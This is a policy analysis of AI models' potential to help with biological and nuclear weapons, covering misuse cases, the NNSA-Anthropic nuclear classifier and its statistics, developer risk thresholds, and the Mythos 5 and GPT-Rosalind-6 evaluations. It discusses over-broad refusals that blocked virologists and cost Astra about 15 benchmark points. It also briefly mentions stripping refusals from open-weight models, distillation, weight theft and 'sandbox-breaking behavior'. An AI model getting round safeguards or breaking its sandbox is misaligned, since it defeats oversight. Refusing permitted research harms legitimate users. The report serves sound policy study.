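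Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who read Anthropic's findings before publication, went further and told Volz they showed "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. The published evidence doesn't establish that. The researchers hid who or where they were, but Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in their countries, so even a scientist working on a vaccine would have had a reason to hide. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

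David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, warns in *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* against either dismissing Anthropic's findings or overreacting to them. He writes that there is now clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. The evidence is certainly clear for the hacking and fraud that Anthropic describes, but much less so for the biology.

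The people in the five cases also don't much resemble Amodei's disturbed loner. They are working scientists, often with state support, who already had much of the ability and whose motives are unknown. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, so they don't show what kind of misuse is most common. Still, the cases are a reason to take the trained biologist in the calculation at least as seriously as the 119 novices.

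The clearest evidence of violent intent among chatbot users involves much more ordinary weapons. OpenAI's automated systems flagged conversations with a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. According to Christian's *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter's Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT*, employees urged the company's leaders to warn the police, but the leaders decided against it. PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* mentions a lawsuit by Florida's attorney general after two other shootings, whose alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning them. Pearl describes a report that members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, and says a good book would probably have helped them as much.

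These cases fit the objection that violent people prefer familiar methods, and none of the accounts describes a biological attack carried out with a chatbot's help. But they don't show what the same people would do if a biological attack were easy, because no chatbot has yet made it easy.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor or ban users as OpenAI and Anthropic did. For example, Anthropic found that a user in China who was building software for attacking air defences also ran a second model on a private network. Anthropic could ban the user from Claude but had no control over the other model.

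Pearl notes that people can also remove an open-weight model's tendency to refuse requests, though researchers are developing ways to make this harder. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering the training text is a more durable safeguard, but not a perfect one. A developer that discovers a serious problem can't recall the copies people already have.

How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Pearl guesses that it could take perhaps two years for anyone to be able to get an uncensored equivalent of a frontier model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has estimated shorter gaps in general ability. In 2024 it estimated that the best open-weight models were about a year behind, and in October 2025 that the average gap was about three months. These two estimates used different methods,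 so the gap may not have shrunk by that much. The gap in biological knowledge also seems fairly short, judging by the open-weight Kimi K3's score on the molecular biology test.

Some developers reduce the gap by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic reports that since February it has disrupted unauthorised attempts by seven Chinese laboratories to do this with Claude. Distillation probably transfers general reasoning and programming ability better than dangerous biological knowledge, because a copy can't learn much from questions the original refuses to answer. But better general reasoning could help someone interpret a scientific paper or a failed experiment.

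If open-weight models are a year behind, restrictions on a new closed model keep its abilities away from most attackers for only about a year. That is still useful if governments and scientists spend the year on better defences. A smaller gap would shorten that delay.

There is still a good case for open-weight models. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. Outside researchers can examine and alter them, which much of the work on making models safer requires. They also limit the power of a few companies to set prices and decide who may use AI. Some of the scientists in Anthropic's report may simply have wanted a good research assistant that the company doesn't sell in their country.

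Supporters of openness also ask for evidence of marginal risk, the danger that open models add to what people can already find on the internet. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and other researchers argued that most studies of open models hadn't shown how large that risk was. The US Commerce Department reached a similar conclusion that July and recommended that the government monitor open-weight models instead of restricting them. President Trump's AI plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged developers to release them.

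The demand for evidence was reasonable, but the answer in 2024 applied to that year's models. Releasing a dangerous model is also a harder mistake to correct than withholding a harmless one, because a company can release a closed model later but can never take back one it has released. Openness is therefore easy to defend for models that are far from dangerous, and harder to defend as models improve.

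A developer can reduce the uncertainty by testing both the model it releases and a version that an attacker might make from it. OpenAI did this before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and concluded that even this version did not reach the company's high-risk threshold. The test could cover only the methods OpenAI knew about then, and people can keep trying new ones on the same weights for years.

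## Could an AI model help someone build a nuclear weapon?

An AI model could probably help someone understand how a nuclear weapon works, and might help a trained person design one on paper. It can't supply the fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosive chain reaction. Getting that material is the hardest part for nearly everyone except a government.

### Why material matters more than knowledge

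Uranium straight from a mine won't work in a bomb. A country has to enrich it, or run a reactor that produces plutonium and then separate the plutonium from the used fuel. Both routes normally take large plants, a lot of money and years of work. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion at the time. More than 80% of that went on the plants that made the enriched uranium and plutonium, and about 4% went on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

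The plants are also hard to hide. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that making fissile material produces detectable emissions or requires large, visible buildings, while assembling a weapon can happen in a small laboratory. International inspectors therefore concentrate on the material, which is hard for a would-be builder to obtain and can reveal a weapons programme. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme until 1991, but eighty years after the first nuclear weapons, only nine countries have them.

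A terrorist group would have to steal or buy the material. Police have seized stolen weapons-usable material several times since the early 1990s, but none of the publicly known seizures involved enough for a bomb. Aum Shinrikyo was also interested in nuclear weapons and bought a sheep station in Western Australia, apparently to look for uranium, but it never came close to building a bomb.

A simple formula shows how this limits what a model can add:

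chance of success = m × d

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting enough nuclear material and, if it does, a 1 in 10 chance of turning it into a working weapon. Its overall chance of success is 1 in a million. An AI model that raised the second chance to 1 in 2 would make success five times as likely, but the overall chance would still be only 5 in a million. Even perfect design advice couldn't raise the overall chance above 1 in 100,000.

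A model might also raise m, for instance by helping someone plan a theft. Amazon's trial of attack plans, described earlier, tested only this part of the nuclear problem and found no material uplift.

### What outsiders have worked out from public sources

In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment, named after the next, or "nth", country that might get the bomb. The laboratory asked physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. Two worked on it at a time. When they wanted the result of an experiment they couldn't run, they described it in writing and the laboratory's experts sent back a likely answer, so they had slightly more help than unclassified sources alone would have provided.

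They finished in 1967, after about three person-years of work. The design was never built, but the laboratory's experts judged it credible, and one of the physicists later said he had learned that it would have been about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

Capable physicists could produce a plausible design sixty years ago, without the internet. A model therefore adds less risk when people like them use it, because they already had a good chance of producing a design without one. The physicists' success is much weaker evidence about people without a physics degree. A model might also let a physicist finish sooner, although design time is not what has kept most countries from having a bomb.

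In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate who called himself a below-average physics student, produced a nuclear weapon design from public information. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* uses his case to show how easy it is to design such a weapon on paper, and adds that the government classified his work. "Easy" is a bit strong, since there was no public test of whether the design would have worked, and a plausible drawing is much easier to produce than a working weapon.

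The best-known legal case is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the explanation together from public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued, and in March a federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily blocked publication.

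Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large industrial base as well as good scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country work faster by avoiding dead ends. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The magazine published the article in November.

Warren's reasoning applies fairly well to chatbots. Helping people avoid dead ends is one of the main things a good model does, and this help is most useful to someone who already has the factories and staff.

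### Information that is secret from the start

The government based its case on the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. The act creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on:

- the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons
- the production of fissile material
- the use of fissile material to produce energy

The category excludes anything the government has declassified, which is why ordinary textbooks on nuclear power are legal.

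Most American secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is secret until an official releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Atomic Energy Act doesn't require the government to have created the information or even to know about it. On this reading, someone who worked out a new weapon design at home would hold classified information as soon as they wrote it down.

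Under the Atomic Energy Act, someone who passes on Restricted Data to harm the United States or help another country can get life in prison. It is less clear whether the government can use the act to silence a private citizen who never had access to its secrets. The *Progressive* case might have settled this, but it ended before a higher court could rule.

This law makes it awkward for a private company to test its own model. If an employee got a good weapon design out of a chatbot, the answer might be Restricted Data, stored on an ordinary company computer and seen by someone without a clearance. The employee also couldn't tell whether the design was good. People with clearances might know, but confirming that a particular answer is right could itself reveal a secret. A company can test a model's knowledge of biology by hiring virologists, writing 200 questions and publishing the scores,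 but it can't do the same for bomb design.

Even the government handles this information cautiously. In June 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after American nuclear weapons, announced a cloud system for secret Restricted Data that it had set up with Amazon Web Services (NNSA, 2026). The agency told FedScoop that no earlier cloud system had received enterprise authorization for this type of classified data (*NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*).

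### How the four kinds of weapon compare

Nuclear weapons are an extreme case among the four types that companies group together as CBRN.

| Weapon | Getting the material | Expertise | Possible scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | extremely hard outside a government | physicists and many kinds of engineer, with much of the information secret | tens of thousands of deaths or far more |
| Radiological | easier, since hospitals and industry use radioactive sources | relatively low | usually few deaths, but costly contamination |
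| Chemical | moderately hard, since governments control many ingredients | trained chemists for the deadliest agents | usually tens or hundreds of deaths, and thousands in the worst military attacks |
| Biological | varies by organism, but a small amount can multiply | specialist laboratory skill, much of it tacit | potentially millions of deaths if the disease spreads |

A 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, shows some of the harm radiological material can do. Scavengers took a radiation source from an abandoned clinic, and people who didn't know what it was passed the glowing contents around. Four people died and about 250 were contaminated. An attacker could do worse, but would find it very hard to kill tens of thousands of people with radiological material.

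Chemical weapons can kill many more people, but the harm depends on how much of the chemical the attacker can make and spread. Iraqi forces used military aircraft in their 1988 chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja, which killed up to about 5,000 people. Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on crowded trains and killed 14.

A contagious disease is different because infected people spread it, so the number of deaths needn't depend on how much the attacker made. The materials are also much easier to get than fissile material, so knowledge and laboratory skill are a large part of what stands in the way. A model can supply some of the knowledge, though the trials have given conflicting results on how much this helps in a laboratory. Developers worry most about biology because an attack could do harm on the scale of a nuclear weapon, and their products might make one easier to carry out.

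A model may help most with a weapon that is less worrying than others. Amazon's trial found that AI materially helped only with radiological plans, the type that would probably kill the fewest people.

### OpenAI's secondary list

OpenAI once treated nuclear risk the same way as biological risk. Under its previous framework, a "beta" version from December 2023, the company tracked four categories of risk, one of which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together. In April 2025, it kept biological and chemical threats on its main list and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a new secondary list, which it introduced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

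OpenAI's nuclear entry covers a model's ability to help someone develop or obtain a nuclear threat, or do so much faster, "while remaining undetected", so a model that helped a country build a bomb openly would seem to fall outside it. If a model reached this level, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government. But it sets no detailed thresholds for nuclear help, though it does for biology, and it doesn't promise to measure the ability before each release.

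The change still seems to hold. OpenAI's newer governance framework counts nuclear attacks as a systemic risk, but when OpenAI describes which levels of ability would be dangerous, it mentions only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI says it gives nuclear threats lower priority partly because fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get. It was rewriting its main framework in August 2026 but doesn't appear to have published a new version.

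Putting biology first is sensible if a company has limited time and staff. Secrecy is a weaker reason for keeping nuclear risk off the main list, because the risk is no smaller when outsiders can't measure it. A company that can't measure the risk itself could ask people with access to the secret information to do so, as Anthropic did.

### Anthropic's work with the nuclear weapons agency

In April 2024 the NNSA began testing whether people could misuse Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, for purposes such as developing nuclear weapons. Its experts used red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that they worked in a top-secret setting, and that Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used in one before. The NNSA then tested the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot programme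 due to run until February 2025. Anthropic didn't disclose the findings, because the subject was so sensitive.

After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that works on conversations as they happen.

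Anthropic considered the classifier harder to check than to build, because the NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations. They therefore used invented prompts. Anthropic generated hundreds from examples the NNSA supplied, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked the labels. Anthropic then made improvements and repeated the process.

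In August 2025 Anthropic published three results from a preliminary test:

- The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts.
- It flagged none of the harmless ones.
- It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

By then Anthropic was already running the classifier on a portion of real Claude traffic, which was messier than the test. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic's own red team, whose members didn't know it was running. That is a better test than the invented prompts, though Anthropic doesn't say how many questions there were or how many the classifier missed.

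Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

### What the test results mean

The classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, which is its false-negative rate. Some reports mistakenly called this its false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* made this mistake and later corrected it. A 5.2% false-positive rate would mean flagging about one in 19 students who asked an innocent question about reactors.

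The real false-positive rate is still uncertain, because the test included few harmless prompts. Anthropic's percentages are enough to work out roughly how many. If h is the share of prompts that were harmful, and the classifier got every harmless one right, then

0.948 × h + 1 × (1 − h) = 0.962

which gives h ≈ 0.73. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* puts the total at more than 300. Out of 300 prompts, about 220 would have been harmful and 80 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

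By the usual statistical standard, a test with no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts can't rule out a false-positive rate of nearly 4%. If the true rate were p, the chance of no false alarms in 80 tries would be (1 − p)^80, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 3.7%. The detection rate is also uncertain, and could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 97%.

In real use, nearly all conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. If, hypothetically, 100 in every million were harmful, the classifier would catch about 95 of them. At the highest false-positive rate consistent with the test results, it would also flag about 37,000 harmless conversations. The true rate may be far lower, but 80 harmless test prompts are too few to show that. The 96.2% accuracy also doesn't apply to real traffic, because nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful.

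Anthropic also doesn't say whether it calculated its results on prompts it hadn't used to improve the classifier. If it used the same prompts, the results probably overstate the classifier's accuracy. None of this makes the classifier a bad idea, especially with a second check on whatever it flags. Anthropic called the test preliminary but still suggested that the classifier wouldn't flag legitimate discussions. The test wasn't enough to support that, and the false alarms about the Middle East soon contradicted it.

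### Is there a danger to detect?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, questioned the exercise in 2025. She called it an unsubstantiated assumption that Anthropic's models would develop nuclear weapons abilities without further training. If the models had never learned from sensitive nuclear material, she argued, a failure to get dangerous answers would show only that they lacked the knowledge, not that the NNSA's questions had been thorough, and so would be a poor basis for a classifier.

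Anthropic replied that much of its safety work is about building protections against risks before they arrive, and cited the classifier as an example.

Khlaaf is right that there is no public evidence of the danger. The findings are secret, so outsiders have to trust a company and an agency that both have reasons to present the work as important. Her argument about sensitive training material is less convincing, because the physicists at Livermore had none either and still produced a credible design from published science. Allison and Herzog argue that commercial developers will push models towards this kind of ability without meaning to, because customers pay for skills in mathematics, programming and scientific reasoning that also apply to weapons. But they don't test any models, and it remains uncertain how closely a model's work would match a trained physicist's.

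Anthropic's reply is a better argument for a cheap precaution than for alarm. Running a classifier on part of the traffic costs the company little compared with building a frontier model. The classifier would be harder to defend if it blocked many students and engineers.

The partnership may not have lasted. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without assurances about mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded by telling most agencies to stop using the company's products immediately, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. Claude was available throughout Livermore, the laboratory that had run the Nth Country Experiment, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). An NNSA spokesperson told Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol.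 30 No. 9* that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology.

It isn't clear what happened to the nuclear testing after that. Anthropic and the government did continue some cooperation. The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) quotes an official as saying that the company and American intelligence agencies had tested secure computer systems together. Anthropic can presumably keep running its classifier without the NNSA, but it would have trouble checking a new version against secret information.

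### What countries could gain

A government that can make its own fissile material has already overcome the barrier that stops everyone else. Countries that got that far and kept going have generally succeeded in building a weapon, so an AI model wouldn't change their chance of success much. But it could save them time or let them manage with fewer specialists, and a smaller team is easier to hide.

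Allison and Herzog think concealment is the main danger. They use the political scientist Vipin Narang's classification of three strategies that countries have followed. Some "hedge", building up civilian nuclear technology while putting off the decision to make a bomb. Others "hide" a weapons programme, or "sprint" for a bomb openly. If AI made secret work easier, more countries might choose to hide. Allison and Herzog suggest that models could help less experienced staff design weapons and produce fissile material, and that 3D printing might let a country make some parts that export controls now keep it from getting.

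They express the contest between hiding and detection as

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

RAI stands for "Relative Advantage Index". P is a country's ability to hide a weapons programme at time t, and D is the rest of the world's ability to detect it. In the index, P starts at 20 and D at 50, so detection begins 30 points ahead. P rises steeply at first, because commercial technology improves quickly, and then levels off. D rises in occasional jumps, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's programme.

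The outcome depends heavily on how fast P and D grow. If P doubled every two years and D never changed, P would overtake D in a little over two and a half years. A single jump of 20 points in D would delay this by about a year. Nobody can measure either quantity, and Allison and Herzog present the index as a way to organise the argument, not as a forecast. It is most useful for showing that detection could fall behind even while it is improving.

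The political scientist Alexander Montgomery is more optimistic, suggesting that countries may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they often have before. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is easier to adopt because so many people already use it at work. They compare it to drones in Ukraine, where hobby racers became the core of the military's drone operations. The comparison is limited because those racers already had the skill the military needed, which was flying drones, whereas using a chatbot for office work teaches nothing about running an enrichment plant.

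Countries that already have nuclear weapons are using these models too. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to give about 15,000 scientists at the US national laboratories access to its models. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that the work includes reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials. OpenAI staff with security clearances were to review how the laboratories used the models for this nuclear work.

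A classifier on a commercial chatbot is unlikely to catch the governments that may have the most to gain. A competent secret weapons programme probably wouldn't describe its work to an American company, since it could run an open-weight model on its own computers or train one. The classifier is more likely to catch individuals, who have almost no chance of getting the material. It might still catch someone as careless as the procurement manager in Moscow.

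## What do AI developers do about this risk that other technology companies do not?

Anthropic's nuclear classifier is a small part of what AI developers do about weapons. Phone makers test their products before release for faults such as batteries that catch fire. AI developers also test for harm a customer might deliberately do with the product, and their safety frameworks are meant to turn the results into restrictions.

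To apply a framework, a company first names an ability it considers dangerous, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It then tests the model for that ability, preferably using a version trained not to refuse, because refusals hide what the model can do. The result determines which safeguards the model needs. Anthropic describes these rules as "if-then" commitments, meaning that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company should add stricter protections.

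OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. According to The Decoder, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

### How the thresholds compare

The table below compares five companies. Anthropic's thresholds come from version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it adopted on 26 May (Anthropic, 2026), and OpenAI's come from its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind, Amazon and Microsoft have similar documents. Developers revise these documents often, so the 2025 entries for the last three companies may be out of date.

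| Developer | Version | Level | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.3, May 2026 | CB-1 | significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a potentially catastrophic chemical or biological weapon |
| Anthropic | 3.3, May 2026 | CB-2 | stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop a novel weapon of this kind |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | High | give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat |
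| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Critical | let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without people |
| Google DeepMind | 3, September 2025 | CBRN uplift 1 | help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Amazon | February 2025 | CBRN threshold | give expert-level instruction that lets a non-expert reliably produce and use a CBRN weapon |
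| Microsoft | February 2025 | CBRN capability | significantly help someone develop and use a CBRN weapon |

Anthropic and OpenAI apply these levels only to chemical and biological weapons, while the other three companies also include nuclear and radiological ones.

Most of the thresholds depend on a vague word such as "significantly", "meaningful" or "severe". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post, points out that OpenAI's High level doesn't specify whether the model has to help 0.01% of novices or all of them. The number of extra people able to make a weapon would differ by a factor of 10,000 between those two readings.

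### One release, from test to restriction

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same model as two products. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which has classifiers that catch risky requests, but only vetted partners could use Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards. Anthropic's 319-page *System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind this decision.

The weapons tests concerned two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, where CB stands for chemical and biological. A model reaches CB-1, which covers known weapons, if it could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree. It reaches CB-2, which covers novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

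Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though it acknowledged that it is hard to be fully confident either way. Experts found that the model could save even them a lot of time. It scored 0.56 on the virology troubleshooting test, compared with 0.22 for experts. It also scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two longer tasks about acquiring a virus, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable.

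CB-2 was harder to judge. The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had reached it came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each working with someone skilled at using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist ones. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, about 36 times as long.

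Anthropic suggests that access to the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. It may be right, but six teams is a very small sample. If chance alone had determined the ranking, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five. All six teams also had Mythos 5, so the exercise can't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. The 72.5 days is an estimate, since nobody did the work the slow way.

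Other tests gave mixed results. In a challenge to predict how unfamiliar RNA sequences would behave, the model scored above the 90th percentile of 57 human participants. In another test, five three-person teams used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, and every plan had at least one critical gap. Reviewers found that the model rarely produced a new idea and preferred complicated designs to simpler ones that were more likely to work. It also sometimes went ahead with a flawed request after detecting the flaw.

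Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was below the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thinks the model can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel weapons and materially improve their chances of success. The model would probably have met a threshold that required only significant help to such teams. Anthropic had revised the definition of CB-2 two weeks before the release, saying the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind. The timing looks awkward, but it matters less because the company released the model with extra restrictions.

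Anthropic restricted Fable 5 more than the verdict required. Its older classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5, it added classifiers that cover most of biology and chemistry, because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and models had become better at real scientific work. When someone in the app asks Fable 5 a question that these classifiers block, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app tells them. Businesses that use the API get a refusal by default but can choose to have the older model answer.

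Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were first available for three days, until they were suspended on 12 June. *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page about the system card by the software vendor Bike4Mind, attributes the suspension to a US government export-control directive. Anthropic later restored both products.

The two-tier arrangement also does little against someone who steals the model's weights. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that tried hard could have a significant chance of obtaining the unrestricted biological abilities this way, but it doesn't believe such states are currently prioritising such theft.

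### Which thresholds have models reached?

Anthropic and OpenAI have announced several decisions of this kind since 2025.

| Date | Model | Decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards | Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed them |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | High for biology | precaution, without definitive evidence |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos 5 | CB-1 but not CB-2 | judgement based on many tests |
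| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Critical for cyberattacks | tests showing that the model met the threshold |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | High for biology, Critical for cyberattacks | OpenAI's evaluations |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 | still below CB-2 | modest improvement over earlier models |

ASL stands for "AI Safety Level", a scale Anthropic modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. ASL-3 combines protections against misuse with stronger security against theft of the model's weights.

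The first two decisions were precautions. Neither company claimed to have shown that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Both thought they could no longer confidently rule it out, and chose to risk being too cautious. Headlines that a model has "reached" a dangerous level often leave out this distinction. Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* includes it, noting that the label doesn't necessarily mean GPT-5 could create a biological weapon.

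OpenAI's cyber decision went further. In August 2026, the company said only that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) compares this to OpenAI's approach to biology a year earlier. After more tests, OpenAI announced on 1 September that it believed Astra met the Critical threshold.

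Tests are unlikely to show how dangerous a model is in biology as clearly as they can for hacking. A company can let a model attack a copy of a computer system and see whether it gets in. The equivalent test in biology would require making a weapon, so companies have to rely on exams, plans and harmless substitutes. Anthropic admits that it could not check in a laboratory whether Mythos 5's biological designs would work. Most decisions about biology will probably remain precautionary, even if the danger becomes real.

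Companies can also score tests cautiously. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a specialised biology model. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI scored it at 85% on a test of hazardous knowledge by counting every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI's usual warning level is 80%. This method probably overstates what the model knows, but it stops a company from mistaking a refusal for ignorance.

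### Classifiers, vetting and refused questions

Anthropic's classifiers examine both the question and the answer, and can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. In 2024, Anthropic also published plans for a slower check on finished conversations, in which a small, cheap model would pass anything suspicious to a more capable one. The company now keeps all conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, including those of business customers, to spot attacks spread over many requests. This reduces privacy for customers who used to have stricter privacy terms.

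Broad classifiers inevitably flag some harmless work. Anthropic said fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered a switch to the older model, but this is an average over all customers, most of whom never ask about biology. A virologist could have lost the use of Fable 5 for most of the working day. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad, but he defended the policy because he thought the realistic alternative was to withhold the model from everyone.

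Anthropic had said it would narrow the restrictions, and has made some progress. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 had about 40% fewer biology blocks than the previous version, and that biology questions now fall back to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, a large share of the earlier blocks inconvenienced researchers without making anyone safer.

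Trusted-access programmes let some of those researchers through. Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which organisations can apply for the less restricted model. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-6 only to approved organisations, which must show that they have:

- a legitimate life-sciences mission and a credible use for the model
- proper governance and control over which employees can use it
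- a qualified person to review its output before it affects an experiment, a publication or an important decision

Companies outside government must also pass business verification and compliance checks. Government bodies apply separately and only for purposes such as biodefence and preparing for health emergencies. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) calls this "trust-based access".

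GPT-Rosalind-6 also makes it unusually easy to measure what ordinary users lose to caution, because it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra and no extra training. On the test of hazardous biological knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and Astra 29.2%. GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 78.3% correctly and Astra 63.3%, taking each model's most common answer over 32 attempts. Since the underlying knowledge is the same, the 15-point gap probably comes mostly from Astra's greater caution. A student with ordinary biology questions would get far fewer refusals, because the test deliberately covers dangerous topics.

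Vetting suits large companies and universities better than independent scientists or small laboratories in poorer countries, which may struggle to prove they have proper governance. It also doesn't establish what an approved user intends, so Bruce Ivins, the FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks, would probably have passed.

### Hiring people who understand weapons

AI developers recruit weapons specialists to write these tests and decide which answers are dangerous. The Jerusalem Post, citing BBC News, reports that Anthropic advertised for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, paying $245,000 to $285,000. Applicants needed at least five years' experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives, and knowledge of dirty bombs. OpenAI offered up to $455,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks.

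Some experts worry that this work could expose models to more weapons information than they would otherwise see. A company can reduce that danger by keeping its test material out of the training data. Exposure is harder to avoid when specialists write examples that teach a model what to refuse.

Companies also hire outsiders to test their models. Anthropic used the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio for parts of its testing. OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to search for dangerous new ideas in GPT-6.2 Astra. They used a version without the normal restrictions, in a secure environment. They found that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats, according to a passage quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). Anthropic's reviewers had noticed the same weakness in Mythos 5, which makes the finding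 more believable.

A company's internal organisation can change quickly, though. In August 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which had worked on extreme risks, and divided responsibility for biological and cyber threats among other departments. Darth Sahara (2026) reported this in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* on the Russian technology site iXBT. The work may continue just as well under other managers, but outsiders now have no single team to hold responsible for it.

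### Companies as their own judges

Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5 tests itself, and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision about how to interpret the results. The company had a great deal of money at stake in that decision. OpenAI also decides for itself which level its models have reached.

Both companies answer partly by pointing to outside testers. The UK's AI Security Institute, METR and the firm Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and the reviewers have needed its approval. These checks are useful, but the company can still decide against the testers' advice.

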